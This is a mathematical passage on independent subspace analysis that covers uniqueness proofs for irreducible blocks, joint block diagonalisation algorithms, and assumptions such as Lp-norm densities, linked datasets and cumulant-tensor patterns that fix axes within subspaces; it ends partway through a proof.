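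## Proof that the subspaces themselves are unique, 2006 to 2012

Theis's 2004 theorem covers blocks that all have the same known size. If the sizes are unknown, every ISA problem with at least two blocks has several solutions, because merging two blocks gives another valid model. The merged block is independent of the remaining ones, and Cardoso's model allows any dependence inside a block. Treating the whole of $x$ as one block even fits any data, without separating anything. A uniqueness theorem for unknown sizes therefore needs a rule against merging.

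### Irreducible blocks

In *Towards a general independent subspace analysis* (2006), Theis proposed allowing only blocks that cannot be split into smaller independent blocks. A random vector $Y$ is an independent component of $X$ if $X = A(Y, Z)$ for some invertible matrix $A$ and some $Z$ independent of $Y$. A vector is irreducible if it has no lower-dimensional independent component. An ISA of $X$ is an invertible linear map that turns $X$ into independent, irreducible blocks. Every random vector has an ISA, because reducible blocks can be split repeatedly until only irreducible ones remain.

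Irreducibility rules out only linear splits. For a point drawn uniformly from a disc, the distance from the centre and the angle are independent, so a nonlinear change of coordinates separates them. The disc is still irreducible, because two independent bounded coordinates with a uniform joint density fill a rectangle, and an invertible linear map can only turn a disc into an ellipse. The idealised heptagon of weekdays is also irreducible, because no invertible linear map can arrange its seven points in a grid. A filled square is reducible at any tilt, because a rotation can align its sides with the axes.

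The rule resolves the earlier example of four independent uniform sources because the only irreducible blocks there are the single sources, which are unique by Comon's theorem.

Theis's definition requires only that the blocks be pairwise independent, which is too weak to make the decomposition unique. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be independent fair coin flips with values $\pm1$, and let $s_3 = s_1s_2$. Any two of these are independent, but together they determine the third. The vector $(s_1, s_2, s_3)$ has four possible outcomes, which are corners of a tetrahedron. If a linear map could split the vector into independent parts, the outcomes would form a two-by-two grid and so lie in a plane. The corners of a tetrahedron do not lie in a plane, so the vector is irreducible. Under the pairwise definition, both the single block and the three separate coordinates would count as an ISA. *Independent Subspace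 Analysis Is Unique, Given Irreducibility* (Gutch and Theis, 2007) requires mutual independence instead, which leaves only the single block.

With that correction, Theis's theorem is that if $x$ has finite covariance and no Gaussian independent component, then any two ISAs of $x$ differ only by invertible maps within the blocks and by the order of blocks of equal size.

### From two decompositions to one block

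The vector version of the Darmois–Skitovich theorem is too weak to prove this, because a coefficient that connects a block of size 2 with a block of size 3 isn't square and so cannot be invertible. Theis sketched a different proof, which reduces the theorem to a statement about two blocks:

1. **Extract one component.** Let $S_1, \dots, S_N$ be the blocks of one ISA and $X$ a block of another. It is enough to show that $X = BS_i$ for some $i$ and some invertible $B$. Two independent blocks $X$ cannot both match the same $S_i$, so the two ISAs then pair off completely.
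2. **Order the blocks by dimension.** This leads to the case of one block $S_1$ with the same dimension $m$ as $X$ and a second block $S_2$ of smaller dimension $n$. Then $X = A_1S_1 + A_2S_2$, where $A_1$ is $m \times m$ and $A_2$ is $m \times n$.
3. **Show that $A_1$ is invertible.**
4. **Show that $A_2$ is zero**, using characteristic functions. This leaves $X = A_1S_1$.

The third step is easy for $m = 2$ and $n = 1$. If $A_1$ had rank one, $S_1$ would move $X$ along one line, and $S_2$ would move it along another. With these two lines as axes, the first coordinate of $X$ would depend only on $S_1$ and the second only on $S_2$. The coordinates would be independent, so $X$ would be reducible. Larger blocks are harder, since $X$ can then combine parts of both blocks and still be irreducible. The argument must also use the independence of $X$ from the remaining coordinates.

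Gutch and Theis rearranged the proof to handle all subspace sizes at once. Suppose an invertible map turns $x$ into two independent parts $X_1$ and $X_2$, which may be reducible. Their main lemma is that every irreducible block $S_k$ lies entirely in one of the two parts.

The theorem follows quickly from this lemma. Let $X_1$ be the smallest block in either ISA, and let $X_2$ combine the other blocks of its ISA. By the lemma, $X_1$ consists of whole blocks of the other ISA. None of those is smaller than $X_1$, so $X_1$ consists of exactly one block. Removing this matched pair and repeating the argument matches the remaining blocks.

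To prove the lemma, whiten everything, so that the map from the blocks to the two parts is orthogonal, and write

$$X_1 = \sum_k A_{1k}S_k, \qquad X_2 = \sum_k A_{2k}S_k.$$

Suppose that some block $S_k$ of dimension $d$ enters both parts, so that neither $A_{1k}$ nor $A_{2k}$ is zero. Inverting the orthogonal map gives

$$S_k = A_{1k}^{\mathsf T}X_1 + A_{2k}^{\mathsf T}X_2.$$

The first term takes values in a subspace $P$ of the block and the second in a subspace $Q$. Together $P$ and $Q$ span the block, so their dimensions add up to at least $d$.

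If the dimensions of $P$ and $Q$ add up to exactly $d$, the subspaces have only the origin in common. Combining a basis of $P$ with a basis of $Q$ then splits the block's coordinates into two groups, one determined by $X_1$ and the other by $X_2$. The groups are independent because $X_1$ and $X_2$ are, so $S_k$ is reducible, contrary to assumption.

If the dimensions add up to more than $d$, then $P$ and $Q$ share a direction. Gutch and Theis state that the block must then contain a Gaussian component, which the theorem also excludes. They give no details of this case, but a short calculation shows why the Gaussian component appears.

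### Why a shared direction must be Gaussian

Let $\psi_k$ be the logarithm of the characteristic function of $S_k$, now a function of a $d$-dimensional vector. Assume for the moment that no characteristic function has a zero, so that the logarithms exist everywhere. The joint characteristic function of $X_1$ and $X_2$ factorises in two ways, as in the proof of Darmois–Skitovich:

$$\sum_k \psi_k\!\left(A_{1k}^{\mathsf T}t_1 + A_{2k}^{\mathsf T}t_2\right) = g(t_1) + h(t_2).$$

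Differentiate once with respect to $t_1$ and once with respect to $t_2$. The right-hand side disappears. The second derivatives exist because the covariance is finite, which is where the proof uses that assumption. Let $H_k$ be the matrix of second derivatives of $\psi_k$ and $u_k$ its argument. Then

$$\sum_k A_{1k}\,H_k(u_k)\,A_{2k}^{\mathsf T} = 0.$$

The full map is invertible, so a suitable choice of $t_1$ and $t_2$ gives the vectors $u_1, \dots, u_N$ any values we like, separately for each block. A sum of terms that vary separately can stay at zero only if every term is constant. At the origin, $H_k(0) = -\mathrm{Cov}(S_k) = -I$. Comparing each term with its value there gives

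$$A_{1k}\,\bigl(H_k(u) + I\bigr)\,A_{2k}^{\mathsf T} = 0 \quad \text{for every } u.$$

In other words, $p^{\mathsf T}(H_k(u) + I)\,q = 0$ for every $p$ in $P$ and every $q$ in $Q$. Now let $r$ be a unit vector that lies in both. Since $r$ is in $P$, the product $r^{\mathsf T}(H_k(u) + I)\,q$ vanishes for every $q$ in $Q$. Since $r$ is also in $Q$ and $H_k$ is symmetric, it vanishes for every vector in $P$ as well. $P$ and $Q$ span the block, so $H_k(u)\,r = -r$ for every $u$. Integrating this equation yields

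$$\psi_k(u) = -\tfrac12\,(r^{\mathsf T}u)^2 + \bigl(\text{a function of the part of } u \text{ perpendicular to } r\bigr).$$

The first term is the logarithm of the characteristic function of a standard Gaussian. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so the coordinate $r^{\mathsf T}S_k$ is Gaussian and independent of the rest of the block.

The same equation completes the fourth step in Theis's version, where $A_{11}$ is invertible. $P$ is then the whole of the first block, and any nonzero $A_{21}$ would create a shared direction, so $A_{21} = 0$. The rows that produce $X_2$ therefore involve only $S_2$, and since they are perpendicular to the rows that produce $X_1$, $A_{12} = 0$ as well.

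Characteristic functions often have zeros. The characteristic function of a uniform variable on $[-\sqrt3, \sqrt3]$, for example, is $\sin(\sqrt3\,t)/(\sqrt3\,t)$, which vanishes at regular intervals. The calculation then holds only near the origin, and extending it takes care because two different distributions can have characteristic functions that agree there. Forré gives a classical example that starts from the triangular function $1 - |t|$. *Uniqueness of Non-Gaussianity-Based Dimension Reduction* (Theis, Kawanabe and Müller, 2011) gives a related proof that works with the characteristic function $\varphi$ itself. The expression $\varphi\,\nabla^2\varphi - \nabla\varphi\,(\nabla\varphi)^{\mathsf T}$ equals $\varphi^2$ times the matrix of second derivatives of $\log\varphi$ and remains defined at the zeros.

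### Collecting the Gaussian directions

A single Gaussian direction is an irreducible block of size one, but several of them can be rotated into one another. Theis therefore collects them all into one additional block, which need not be irreducible. The data again determine the subspace of this block and the subspace that holds everything else.

Theis, Kawanabe and Müller prove the second part of that claim. They write $x$ as a linear mixture of a non-Gaussian part and an independent Gaussian part, and show that the two subspaces are unique exactly when the non-Gaussian part has the smallest possible dimension. With one uniform source and two Gaussian ones, for example, a two-dimensional non-Gaussian part could combine the uniform source with any direction in the Gaussian plane, so there are infinitely many choices. The smallest non-Gaussian part is the line of the uniform source, which leaves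 the whole plane for the Gaussians.

A Gaussian coordinate can be moved to the Gaussian block only if it is independent of the other coordinates. For example, let $g$ be a standard Gaussian, let $\varepsilon$ be an independent coin flip with values $\pm1$, and consider the pair $(g, \varepsilon g)$. Both coordinates are Gaussian and they are uncorrelated, but they always have the same absolute value, so every point lies on one of two crossing diagonals. The pair is therefore irreducible and belongs to the non-Gaussian part.

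Theis and colleagues also tested a simple way to estimate the dimension of the non-Gaussian part. They ran their algorithm many times on purely Gaussian data and took the 95th percentile of the largest eigenvalue as a threshold. The estimate was the number of eigenvalues from the actual data that exceeded this threshold. On seven kinds of synthetic mixture, with 100 repetitions, it was correct in 99% of runs and off by one in the rest. The mixtures satisfied the model, so this was a favourable setting.

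Together, the two results give the general theorem that every random vector with a finite covariance has an ISA. This ISA is unique up to reordering blocks of equal size and applying invertible maps within each irreducible block and within the Gaussian block.

### Block sizes without a basis

Any two ISAs match block by block, so they have the same number of blocks and the same block sizes. An analyst who knows the distribution doesn't have to choose these numbers, whereas in PCA the analyst usually has to judge how many axes to keep. After whitening, the orthogonal projector onto each block is also unique. Gutch and Theis followed their 2007 proof with a longer treatment in 2012, which included an algorithm based on the proof. Cai and Li (2020), in *Identification of Matrix Joint Block Diagonalization*, credit the general uniqueness result to these two papers.

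The 2007 paper also introduced the extraction of a single irreducible block, without decomposing the rest. Because the subspaces are unique, any irreducible independent component that an algorithm extracts must be one of the blocks of the complete ISA. Gutch and Theis suggest that extracting one block may be easier than finding all of them at once.

The theorem does not determine a basis within a block. Irreducibility does not determine one either, because every invertible linear image of an irreducible block is also irreducible. Theis and colleagues state that one cannot choose a basis within the non-Gaussian subspace without additional knowledge.

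A more practical limitation is that the theorem concerns exact independence. If two irreducible blocks depend on each other even very weakly, and no linear map removes the dependence, they form one larger irreducible block. Clock times and weekdays are slightly dependent in ordinary writing, so an exact ISA could merge their subspaces even if a language model represents them separately. Any method for real data must therefore tolerate some dependence, and the uniqueness theorem then no longer applies directly. Theis warns that a decomposition into groups that are merely as independent as possible can vary with the measure of dependence and the algorithm.

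Finite samples cause the same difficulty even when the blocks are exactly independent, because sampling error always produces some apparent dependence. Gutch and Theis expected that enough samples would identify the true blocks, but left the proof to future work. One of their simulations shows that an incomplete search can mislead. They drew 10,000 samples from two independent sources, the edges of a three-dimensional cube and a solid disc, and applied 200,000 random orthogonal matrices to them. For each matrix, they measured the dependence between the first three coordinates and the last two by summing squared fourth-order cumulants. The measure had three separate minima. One corresponded to the correct blocks, while at the other two, one or two axes of the cube had changed places with axes of the disc. They then ran a local search from the best matrix at each minimum.

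| Axes exchanged between cube and disc | Lowest dependence among the random matrices | After the local search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0135 | 0.0002 |
| One | 0.0107 | 0.0055 |
| Two | 0.0285 | 0.0053 |

Among the random matrices, a wrong solution had the lowest value. The correct solution was clearly better only after the local search, and its value was still not exactly zero.

### Joint block diagonalisation

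A practical algorithm needs a quicker test for independence than comparing whole distributions. Theis's method uses fourth-order cumulants. For whitened data $z$ and any $n \times n$ matrix $M$, define

$$C(M) = \mathbb{E}\!\left[(z^{\mathsf T}Mz)\,zz^{\mathsf T}\right] - M - M^{\mathsf T} - \mathrm{tr}(M)\,I.$$

In the coordinates of the true sources, the entry of $C(M)$ in row $a$ and column $b$ is a weighted sum of fourth cumulants that all involve both $s_a$ and $s_b$. These cumulants are zero if $s_a$ and $s_b$ belong to different blocks, so $C(M)$ is block-diagonal in these coordinates for every $M$.

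The task is now a matrix algebra problem called joint block diagonalisation (JBD). Given symmetric matrices $M_1, \dots, M_K$, the goal is to find an orthogonal matrix $E$ such that every $E^{\mathsf T}M_kE$ is block-diagonal, with as many blocks as possible. If $E$ is a solution, so is $ED$ for every block-diagonal orthogonal matrix $D$. This is again the freedom to rotate within each block.

Theis first tested the matrix step alone. He generated 100 block-diagonal matrices of size $40 \times 40$, with blocks of size 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 5, 6, 6, 6 and 6 and random entries between $-1$ and $1$. He then applied the same random orthogonal change of basis to all of them and added Gaussian noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 dB, which means the signal had about three times the power of the noise. The algorithm found all ten block sizes and recovered the change of basis, up to the order of blocks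 of equal size and transforms within each block. This is good evidence that the method copes with noise in the matrices, but the noise in this test was independent from entry to entry, and errors in estimated cumulants generally are not.

Starting from data was harder. Theis mixed sources of dimension 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3, ten dimensions in total, with densities shaped like letters and geometrical figures, and drew 10,000 samples. The algorithm found sources of dimension 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 because it had split one of the two-dimensional sources into two single coordinates. Joining those two coordinates restored the source, but choosing the right pair required knowing the correct grouping in advance. Theis found the result quite sensitive to the threshold below which the algorithm treats a matrix entry as zero.

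A second test used two Gaussian sources, one uniform source and a two-dimensional block, with 100,000 samples. The algorithm separated the Gaussian plane from the rest almost perfectly in 99 of 100 runs and failed badly in the remaining run.

A list of matrices also contains less information than a distribution, and irreducible blocks need not be unique for it. Cai and Li give an example with matrices of the form

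$$\begin{pmatrix}0&a&0&0\\a&b&0&0\\0&0&0&a\\0&0&a&c\end{pmatrix},$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ vary from one matrix to the next. No change of basis splits the two-by-two blocks further for all the matrices at once. Still, there is an invertible matrix $T$ that mixes the two blocks and satisfies $TM_kT^{\mathsf T} = M_k$ for every matrix in the list, so the subspaces are ambiguous. This $T$ is not orthogonal. For orthogonal changes of basis, *Sparse additive function decompositions facing basis transforms* (2024) proves that any two finest solutions have the same number of blocks, although the matrix $E$ is not unique.

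Cai and Li also give a guarantee for noisy matrices. If the noise-free problem has a unique solution and the noise is small enough, their algorithm finds the right block sizes, and the error in the recovered solution is at most proportional to the noise. The noise limit depends on how close any block is to splitting further and how close the problem is to having a second solution. Both quantities depend on the noise-free matrices, which an analyst doesn't have.

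Matrix size is another obstacle. Common algorithms repeatedly rotate pairs of axes, and Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *An NPDo Approach for Principal Joint Block Diagonalization* that these algorithms quickly become impractical for matrices of 300 by 300 or larger. A single pass over all pairs takes 44,850 rotations at that size, and would take about 8.4 million for the 4,096 coordinates of a Llama-3.1-8B activation. Li and colleagues therefore look for only a few dominant blocks, in a lower-dimensional subspace.

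### Axes chosen by an algorithm's objective

Theis ran three ICA algorithms, FastICA, JADE and Extended Infomax, on random mixtures of a two-dimensional irreducible source and a one-dimensional source. Over 100 runs, he compared the estimated mixing matrix with the true one, ignoring the order and scale of the columns. None of the algorithms recovered the matrix in any run, but JADE and Extended Infomax did recover the plane and the line corresponding to the two sources.

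JADE could not be expected to recover the matrix, since the basis inside the plane is free. Its objective explains why it recovers the subspaces. JADE jointly diagonalises the matrices $C(M)$ by searching for an orthogonal $E$ that minimises the sum of the squares of all their off-diagonal entries. A rotation does not change the sum of the squares of all entries, so this is equivalent to maximising the sum of the squares of the diagonal entries. If the data contain a block, generally no $E$ makes all the matrices exactly diagonal, and JADE looks for the one that comes closest by this measure.

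Abed-Meraim and Belouchrani had proposed diagonalising in this way and then grouping the resulting axes into blocks in *Algorithms for joint block diagonalization* (2004). Theis proved part of the conjecture behind this procedure. He calls a JBD block-optimal if it has the largest sum of squared diagonal entries among all rotations within the blocks, and he showed that every exact block-optimal JBD is a local optimum of the joint diagonalisation objective. The theorem does not rule out other local optima that mix the blocks.

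For a single pair of axes, it is easy to check why mixing doesn't pay. Take one axis from each of two blocks, and let a matrix have diagonal entries $a$ and $b$ there. The off-diagonal entry between them is zero. Turning the two axes by an angle $\theta$ changes the sum of the squared diagonal entries by

$$-\tfrac12\,(a-b)^2\sin^2 2\theta,$$

which is never positive. Within a block, the off-diagonal entries need not be zero, and a rotation can increase the sum. The algorithm therefore keeps turning the axes inside a block until its objective stops improving. The independence of the blocks plays no part in where it stops.

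How the objective selects the axes is clearest in a block of size 2 with only two matrices:

$$M_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_2 = w\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

$M_1$ is diagonal in the original axes and $M_2$ in axes turned by 45°. No pair of axes diagonalises both. After a rotation by $\theta$, the sum of the squared diagonal entries is

$$2\cos^2 2\theta + 2w^2\sin^2 2\theta.$$

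The original axes are optimal for $w = 0.5$, and axes turned by 45° are optimal for $w = 2$. For $w = 1$, the sum is 2 at every angle, so the resulting axes depend on the starting point. The factor $w$ can be a matter of convention, because an analyst may choose which matrices $C(M)$ to include and how to weight them, but these choices don't change the plane.

For a fixed list of matrices with $w \neq 1$, another run, or another large sample from the same distribution, would give the same optimal axes up to order and sign. These axes are the directions in which certain fourth-order statistics of the data come closest to a diagonal form. Agreement between runs is therefore not evidence that the ISA model itself determines the axes.

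In *Independent Subspace Analysis Using Three Scatter Matrices*, Nordhausen and Oja (2011) give an explicit rule for choosing the axes within each subspace. A scatter matrix is a symmetric, positive definite matrix that summarises the spread of a distribution and transforms as the covariance does under a linear map of the data. Nordhausen and Oja select the axes by requiring one scatter matrix to be the identity and a second to be diagonal with distinct entries. They then use a third to determine which axes belong to the same subspace. Changing the first two scatter matrices can give different axes within the same subspace.

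With a finite sample, the choice of scatter matrices also affected the estimated subspaces. Nordhausen and Oja mixed an exponential source with two planar sources shaped like the letters μ and Λ, and drew 1,000 samples. Pairing the ordinary covariance with a matrix of fourth moments gave poor estimates of the subspaces, while two scatter matrices that are less sensitive to outliers did much better. Nordhausen and Oja concluded that no combination is best for all distributions and advised trying several.

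Within a block with full rotational symmetry, such as the disc, every scatter matrix must be a multiple of the identity, so trying several scatter matrices would not determine any axes.

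## Extra assumptions that fix a basis inside a subspace, 2006 to 2025

So far, the axes inside a block have come from an algorithm's objective or from a pair of scatter matrices. Independence between blocks never determines these axes, because it holds whatever basis is used inside each block. An analyst can sometimes determine them by also assuming something about the form of the sources' distribution inside a block.

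In whitened data, a change of basis within a block turns its sources $s$ into $Qs$, where $Q$ is orthogonal. With an extra assumption, a new basis is acceptable only if $Qs$ also satisfies the assumption. If the assumption is that the block has a particular density $p$, the acceptable matrices are those with $p(Qs) = p(s)$ for every $s$. These matrices form the symmetry group of $p$, so the basis is determined only up to this group. The group contains every orthogonal matrix if $p$ is uniform on a disc, but only the eight signed permutations if $p$ is uniform on a square with its sides parallel to the axes.

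In the weekday heptagon example, much of the answer can come from the assumption. Suppose an analyst assumes that a block consists of seven equally likely points at the corners of a regular heptagon, with one corner on the first axis. Seven rotations and seven reflections preserve this arrangement, so 14 bases fit the data instead of infinitely many. The data determine where the corners are, but the analyst chose to put the first axis through one of them.

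### Densities that depend on an Lp norm

A less specific assumption is that the density of a block depends only on its $L_p$ norm,

$$\lVert s\rVert_p = \Bigl(\sum_j |s_j|^p\Bigr)^{1/p}.$$

In the plane, the points with $L_p$ norm 1 form a diamond for $p = 1$ and a circle for $p = 2$, and they approach a square as $p$ grows. In 2000, Hyvärinen and Hoyer modeled image patches with the case $p = 2$, using a likelihood that depends only on the norm.

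Every orthogonal matrix preserves the $L_p$ norm when $p = 2$, but for any other $p$ the only orthogonal matrices that do are signed permutations. Let $q$ be a column of an orthogonal matrix that preserves the $L_p$ norm. The matrix maps a unit vector along one of the axes to $q$, so $\sum_i q_i^2 = 1$ and $\sum_i |q_i|^p = 1$. Since no entry of $q$ is larger than 1 in absolute value, for $p < 2$ each $|q_i|^p$ is at least $q_i^2$, with equality only if $q_i$ is 0, 1 or −1. The two sums can therefore be equal only if $q$ has a single nonzero entry. For $p > 2$ the inequality is reversed and the same conclusion follows. So if the density is a decreasing function of the $L_p$ norm and $p \neq 2$ is known, the axes of the block are identified up to order and sign.

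These axes are harder to estimate from data when $p$ is close to 2. A unit vector halfway between two axes has $L_p$ norm $2^{1/p-1/2}$, compared with 1 for a unit vector along an axis. This norm is 1.41 for $p = 1$ and 0.84 for $p = 4$. For $p = 1.9$ it is 1.02, so a small sample would look almost rotationally symmetric.

Sinz and Bethge (2010), in *Lp-nested symmetric distributions*, generalised such densities by nesting norms inside one another. ISA corresponds to a nesting with two levels, an inner norm for each block and an outer one that combines the blocks:

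$$f(s) = \Bigl(\sum_{i} \lVert \mathbf{s}_i\rVert_{p_i}^{\,p_0}\Bigr)^{1/p_0}.$$

If the density is proportional to $\exp(-f(s)^{p_0})$, it is a product of one factor per block, so the blocks are independent. The inner exponent $p_i$ then determines which linear transformations of block $i$ leave the density unchanged. If $p_i = 2$, these include all rotations of the block, while any other value allows only signed permutations. If $p_i = p_0$, the block's factor splits into one factor per coordinate, so the coordinates are independent and the block is reducible. *Independent Subspace Analysis for Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) uses this kind of distribution as a prior for learned representations. The choice of exponents in such a prior also determines whether single coordinates inside a subspace have a definite direction.

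### Linked datasets

Axes can also come from the way the data were collected. Researchers who record brain activity from several people, for instance, have one mixture per person and expect similar sources in each. Anderson, Fu and colleagues (2013), in *Independent Vector Analysis*, analyse a model for this situation. There are $K$ datasets with $N$ sources each, and every dataset has its own mixing matrix:

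$$x^{[k]} = A^{[k]}s^{[k]}, \qquad k = 1, \dots, K.$$

The sources within a dataset are independent of each other, but each may depend on the source with the same index in other datasets.

Stacking all the datasets into one long vector gives an ISA model with $N$ blocks of size $K$, where each block holds the versions of one source. In ordinary ISA, any invertible $K \times K$ matrix could change the basis of a block. Here, most such matrices would combine sources from different people's recordings, which the model does not allow because each mixing matrix acts on only one dataset. Each block contains one coordinate from each dataset, so the only remaining freedom inside a block is to rescale each coordinate.

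The links between datasets can even separate Gaussian sources, which is impossible in a single dataset without some further structure. Take two people and two Gaussian sources of unit variance. Let the first source have correlation $\rho_1$ between the two people and the second $\rho_2$. After whitening each dataset separately, the covariance between them is

$$\mathrm{Cov}\bigl(z^{[1]}, z^{[2]}\bigr) = \tilde{A}^{[1]}\begin{pmatrix}\rho_1 & 0\\ 0 & \rho_2\end{pmatrix}\tilde{A}^{[2]\mathsf T}.$$

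This is a singular value decomposition, which determines both orthogonal matrices up to order and signs if $|\rho_1| \neq |\rho_2|$. For example, the sources are identifiable if the correlations are 0.9 and 0.3, but not if they are 0.6 and −0.6. For two datasets, the procedure is classical canonical correlation analysis.

Anderson and colleagues prove that, in general, if samples are drawn independently, identification fails exactly when two sources have matching Gaussian parts in some group of datasets. Each part must be independent of the same source's versions in the remaining datasets, and rescaling must turn one part's covariance matrix into the other's. A separate condition determines whether the sources can be put in the same order in every dataset. Two sources with no dependence across datasets can still be separated if they are non-Gaussian, but they cannot be matched from one dataset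 to another.

Lahat and Jutten's joint version of ISA allows a component to have several dimensions in each dataset. Knowing which dataset each coordinate comes from then only partly fixes the component's basis. In their simulation with six datasets, the component with four dimensions per dataset has 24 stacked coordinates. A general invertible change of basis on these coordinates has 576 free entries. The dataset labels restrict it to a separate invertible $4 \times 4$ matrix for each dataset, which leaves 96 free entries. Within each dataset, the four axes remain as arbitrary as in ordinary ISA.

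### Cumulant tensors

Knowing the whole density of a block, or even just its exponent $p$, is a strong assumption. Algebraic statisticians have looked for weaker assumptions about cumulant tensors that still determine the axes.

The cumulant tensor of order $d$ is a symmetric array with $d$ indices. Its entries are derivatives of the logarithm of the moment generating function $\mathbb{E}[e^{t^{\mathsf T}s}]$. For the entry $\kappa_{ijk}$, for example, one differentiates this logarithm once with respect to each of $t_i$, $t_j$ and $t_k$ and then sets $t = 0$. The second-order tensor is the covariance matrix. For variables with zero mean, the third-order entries are $\kappa_{ijk} = \mathbb{E}[s_is_js_k]$, and the fourth-order entries are

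$$\kappa_{ijkl} = \mathbb{E}[s_is_js_ks_l] - \mathbb{E}[s_is_j]\,\mathbb{E}[s_ks_l] - \mathbb{E}[s_is_k]\,\mathbb{E}[s_js_l] - \mathbb{E}[s_is_l]\,\mathbb{E}[s_js_k].$$

For whitened variables, the diagonal entry $\kappa_{iiii}$ is the excess kurtosis of $s_i$. Replacing $s$ with $Qs$ makes each new entry a weighted sum of the old ones, where the weights are products of entries of $Q$. If the generating function is finite near zero, the coordinates are independent exactly when the cumulant tensors of every order are diagonal.

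Independence therefore imposes infinitely many conditions. Mesters and Zwiernik (2022), in *Non-Independent Components Analysis*, asked which conditions on a single tensor $T$ are enough. They fix a pattern of zeros and write $V$ for the set of tensors that have it. If the true sources fit the pattern, the data allow exactly the matrices in

$$\mathcal{G}_T(V) = \{\,Q \text{ orthogonal} : \text{the tensor of } Qs \text{ lies in } V\,\}.$$

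This set replaces the symmetry group, although it can depend on $T$ and need not be a group. The aim is to find patterns for which it contains only signed permutations.

One such pattern is a diagonal tensor of any order $r \geq 3$ with at most one zero on the diagonal. The proof represents $T$ by the polynomial $\sum_i T_{i\dots i}x_i^r$, whose matrix of second derivatives is diagonal. If that matrix stays diagonal after a rotation, and some row of $Q$ has nonzero entries in columns $j$ and $k$, then the second derivatives with respect to $x_j$ and $x_k$ must be equal. This would require

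$$T_{j\dots j}\,x_j^{r-2} = T_{k\dots k}\,x_k^{r-2}$$

for all values of $x_j$ and $x_k$, which is possible only if both diagonal entries are zero. So Comon's conclusion follows from one diagonal tensor, and the sources may depend on each other in ways that affect only tensors of other orders.

Many realistic sources do not have a diagonal fourth-order tensor. For example, the returns of two stocks may both vary more in turbulent weeks, so that their squares are correlated and $\kappa_{1122}$ is nonzero. For such cases, Mesters and Zwiernik use reflectionally invariant tensors, which stay the same when the sign of any coordinate is changed. An entry of such a tensor can be nonzero only if every index appears an even number of times. At order four this allows $\kappa_{iiii}$ and $\kappa_{iijj}$ but not $\kappa_{1112}$ or $\kappa_{1123}$.

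This pattern determines the axes up to order and sign if the sums $\sum_l \kappa_{lljj}$ are all distinct. At order four, the proof uses the matrix $S$ with entries $S_{jk} = \sum_l \kappa_{lljk}$, which is the matrix $C(I)$ from joint block diagonalisation. A rotation $Q$ of the sources turns $S$ into $QSQ^{\mathsf T}$. If the tensor is reflectionally invariant both before and after the rotation, then $S$ and $QSQ^{\mathsf T}$ are both diagonal. The eigenvectors of a diagonal matrix with distinct diagonal entries lie along the coordinate axes, so $Q$ must be a signed permutation.

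Mesters and Zwiernik tested the fourth-order method on two sources with a shared random scale, using 1,000 datasets of 200 samples each and an error measure that is 0 for perfect recovery. When the unscaled sources had two well-separated peaks, the fourth-order method had an error of 0.12, while the ICA algorithms FastICA and JADE had errors of 0.66 and 0.67. These results are weaker evidence than they look, partly because the theorem did not apply. Both sources had the same distribution in each test, so the sums in the condition were equal. In another test the unscaled sources were Gaussian, which makes the pair rotationally symmetric, so no method can learn the angle from the data. FastICA and JADE scored about 0.44, the average error of a uniformly random angle, but the fourth-order method scored 0.30. Some of its lead must therefore come from something other than the data, such as how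 the simulation drew the true matrices or where the search began.

### Block patterns in a single cumulant

Garrote-López and Stephenson apply the same approach to sources grouped into blocks. If the blocks are independent, every cumulant tensor entry whose indices belong to more than one block is zero. They assume only that a single cumulant tensor has this pattern, which is weaker than independence, and ask which orthogonal matrices preserve the pattern.

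Any matrix $Q$ that rotates within blocks or exchanges blocks of equal size preserves the block structure. Their theorem shows that no other matrix does so for a generic tensor of order three or higher, provided that each piece of $Q$ connecting two blocks is either zero or of full rank. (A property holds generically if the exceptions satisfy some polynomial equation and so have probability zero under a random choice.) This rank condition extends the one in Theis's 2004 theorem to blocks of different sizes. An analyst with a single solution cannot check either condition.

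If the tensor has even order, the blocks have equal size, and the part of the tensor inside each block is reflectionally invariant with distinct sums, then $Q$ can only reorder the blocks and apply signed permutations within them. The zeros between blocks determine the subspaces, and the zeros within each block determine its axes.

The requirement of distinct sums is necessary, although one of Garrote-López and Stephenson's corollaries omits it. That corollary assumes that the coordinates within a block are mean independent, meaning that the expected value of each coordinate does not depend on the others. A uniform distribution on a disc centred at zero satisfies this assumption, since for any value of one coordinate the other is symmetric around zero. But rotating the disc leaves the distribution unchanged, so its axes are not identifiable.

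They also show why the rank condition matters, using an example with two blocks of size 2. Here $Q$ is the orthogonal $4 \times 4$ matrix with $-\tfrac12$ in every diagonal entry and $\tfrac12$ everywhere else, and all four of its $2 \times 2$ pieces have rank one. Rotating the axes of each block by 45° gives coordinates proportional to $s_1 + s_2$ and $s_1 - s_2$ in the first block, and $s_3 + s_4$ and $s_3 - s_4$ in the second. In these coordinates, $Q$ exchanges the two sums and reverses the signs of the two differences, so each new block contains one direction from each old block.

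This exchange normally destroys the block pattern, but it preserves the pattern at order three if the third cumulant of each block is diagonal in the turned axes. The sum and the difference can still depend on each other through fourth or higher cumulants, in which case the blocks may be irreducible and the full distribution determines both planes. The third cumulant alone would not distinguish the correct planes from the mixed ones. If a block is symmetric around zero, its third cumulant is zero and allows any mixing.

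Garrote-López and Stephenson also consider a block of size 2 next to a single source at order three. They report from simulations that every generic tensor allows some matrices that mix the two, but a direct check suggests that such matrices exist only for exceptional tensors. Exchanging the single source with a direction $w$ in the block requires $\kappa_{wwv} = 0$ and $\kappa_{wvv} = 0$, where $v$ is the perpendicular direction in the block. These are two equations in one angle, and for most third cumulants no angle satisfies both. So mixing is possible here only if the third cumulant of the block splits.

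### Pairwise mean independence

Ribot and colleagues found how far independence can be weakened before the axes are lost. Their condition is pairwise mean independence,

$$\mathbb{E}[s_i \mid s_j] = \mathbb{E}[s_i] \quad \text{for all } i \neq j,$$

which means that knowing one source does not change the expected value of another. It may still change the variance, or anything else about the distribution.

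Pairwise mean independence is weaker than independence but stronger than zero correlation. For example, if $z$ is a standard Gaussian variable, then $z$ and $z^2$ are uncorrelated but not pairwise mean independent, because $z$ determines $z^2$ and the expected value of $z^2$ given $z$ therefore varies with $z$. The expected value of $z$ given $z^2$ is always zero, because $z$ and $-z$ are equally likely. Each pair of sources therefore contributes two separate conditions, since one can hold when the other fails.

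In terms of cumulants, pairwise mean independence means that $\kappa_{ij\dots j} = 0$ for all $i \neq j$ at every order, again assuming a finite generating function. One direction of the proof is short. For variables with zero mean,

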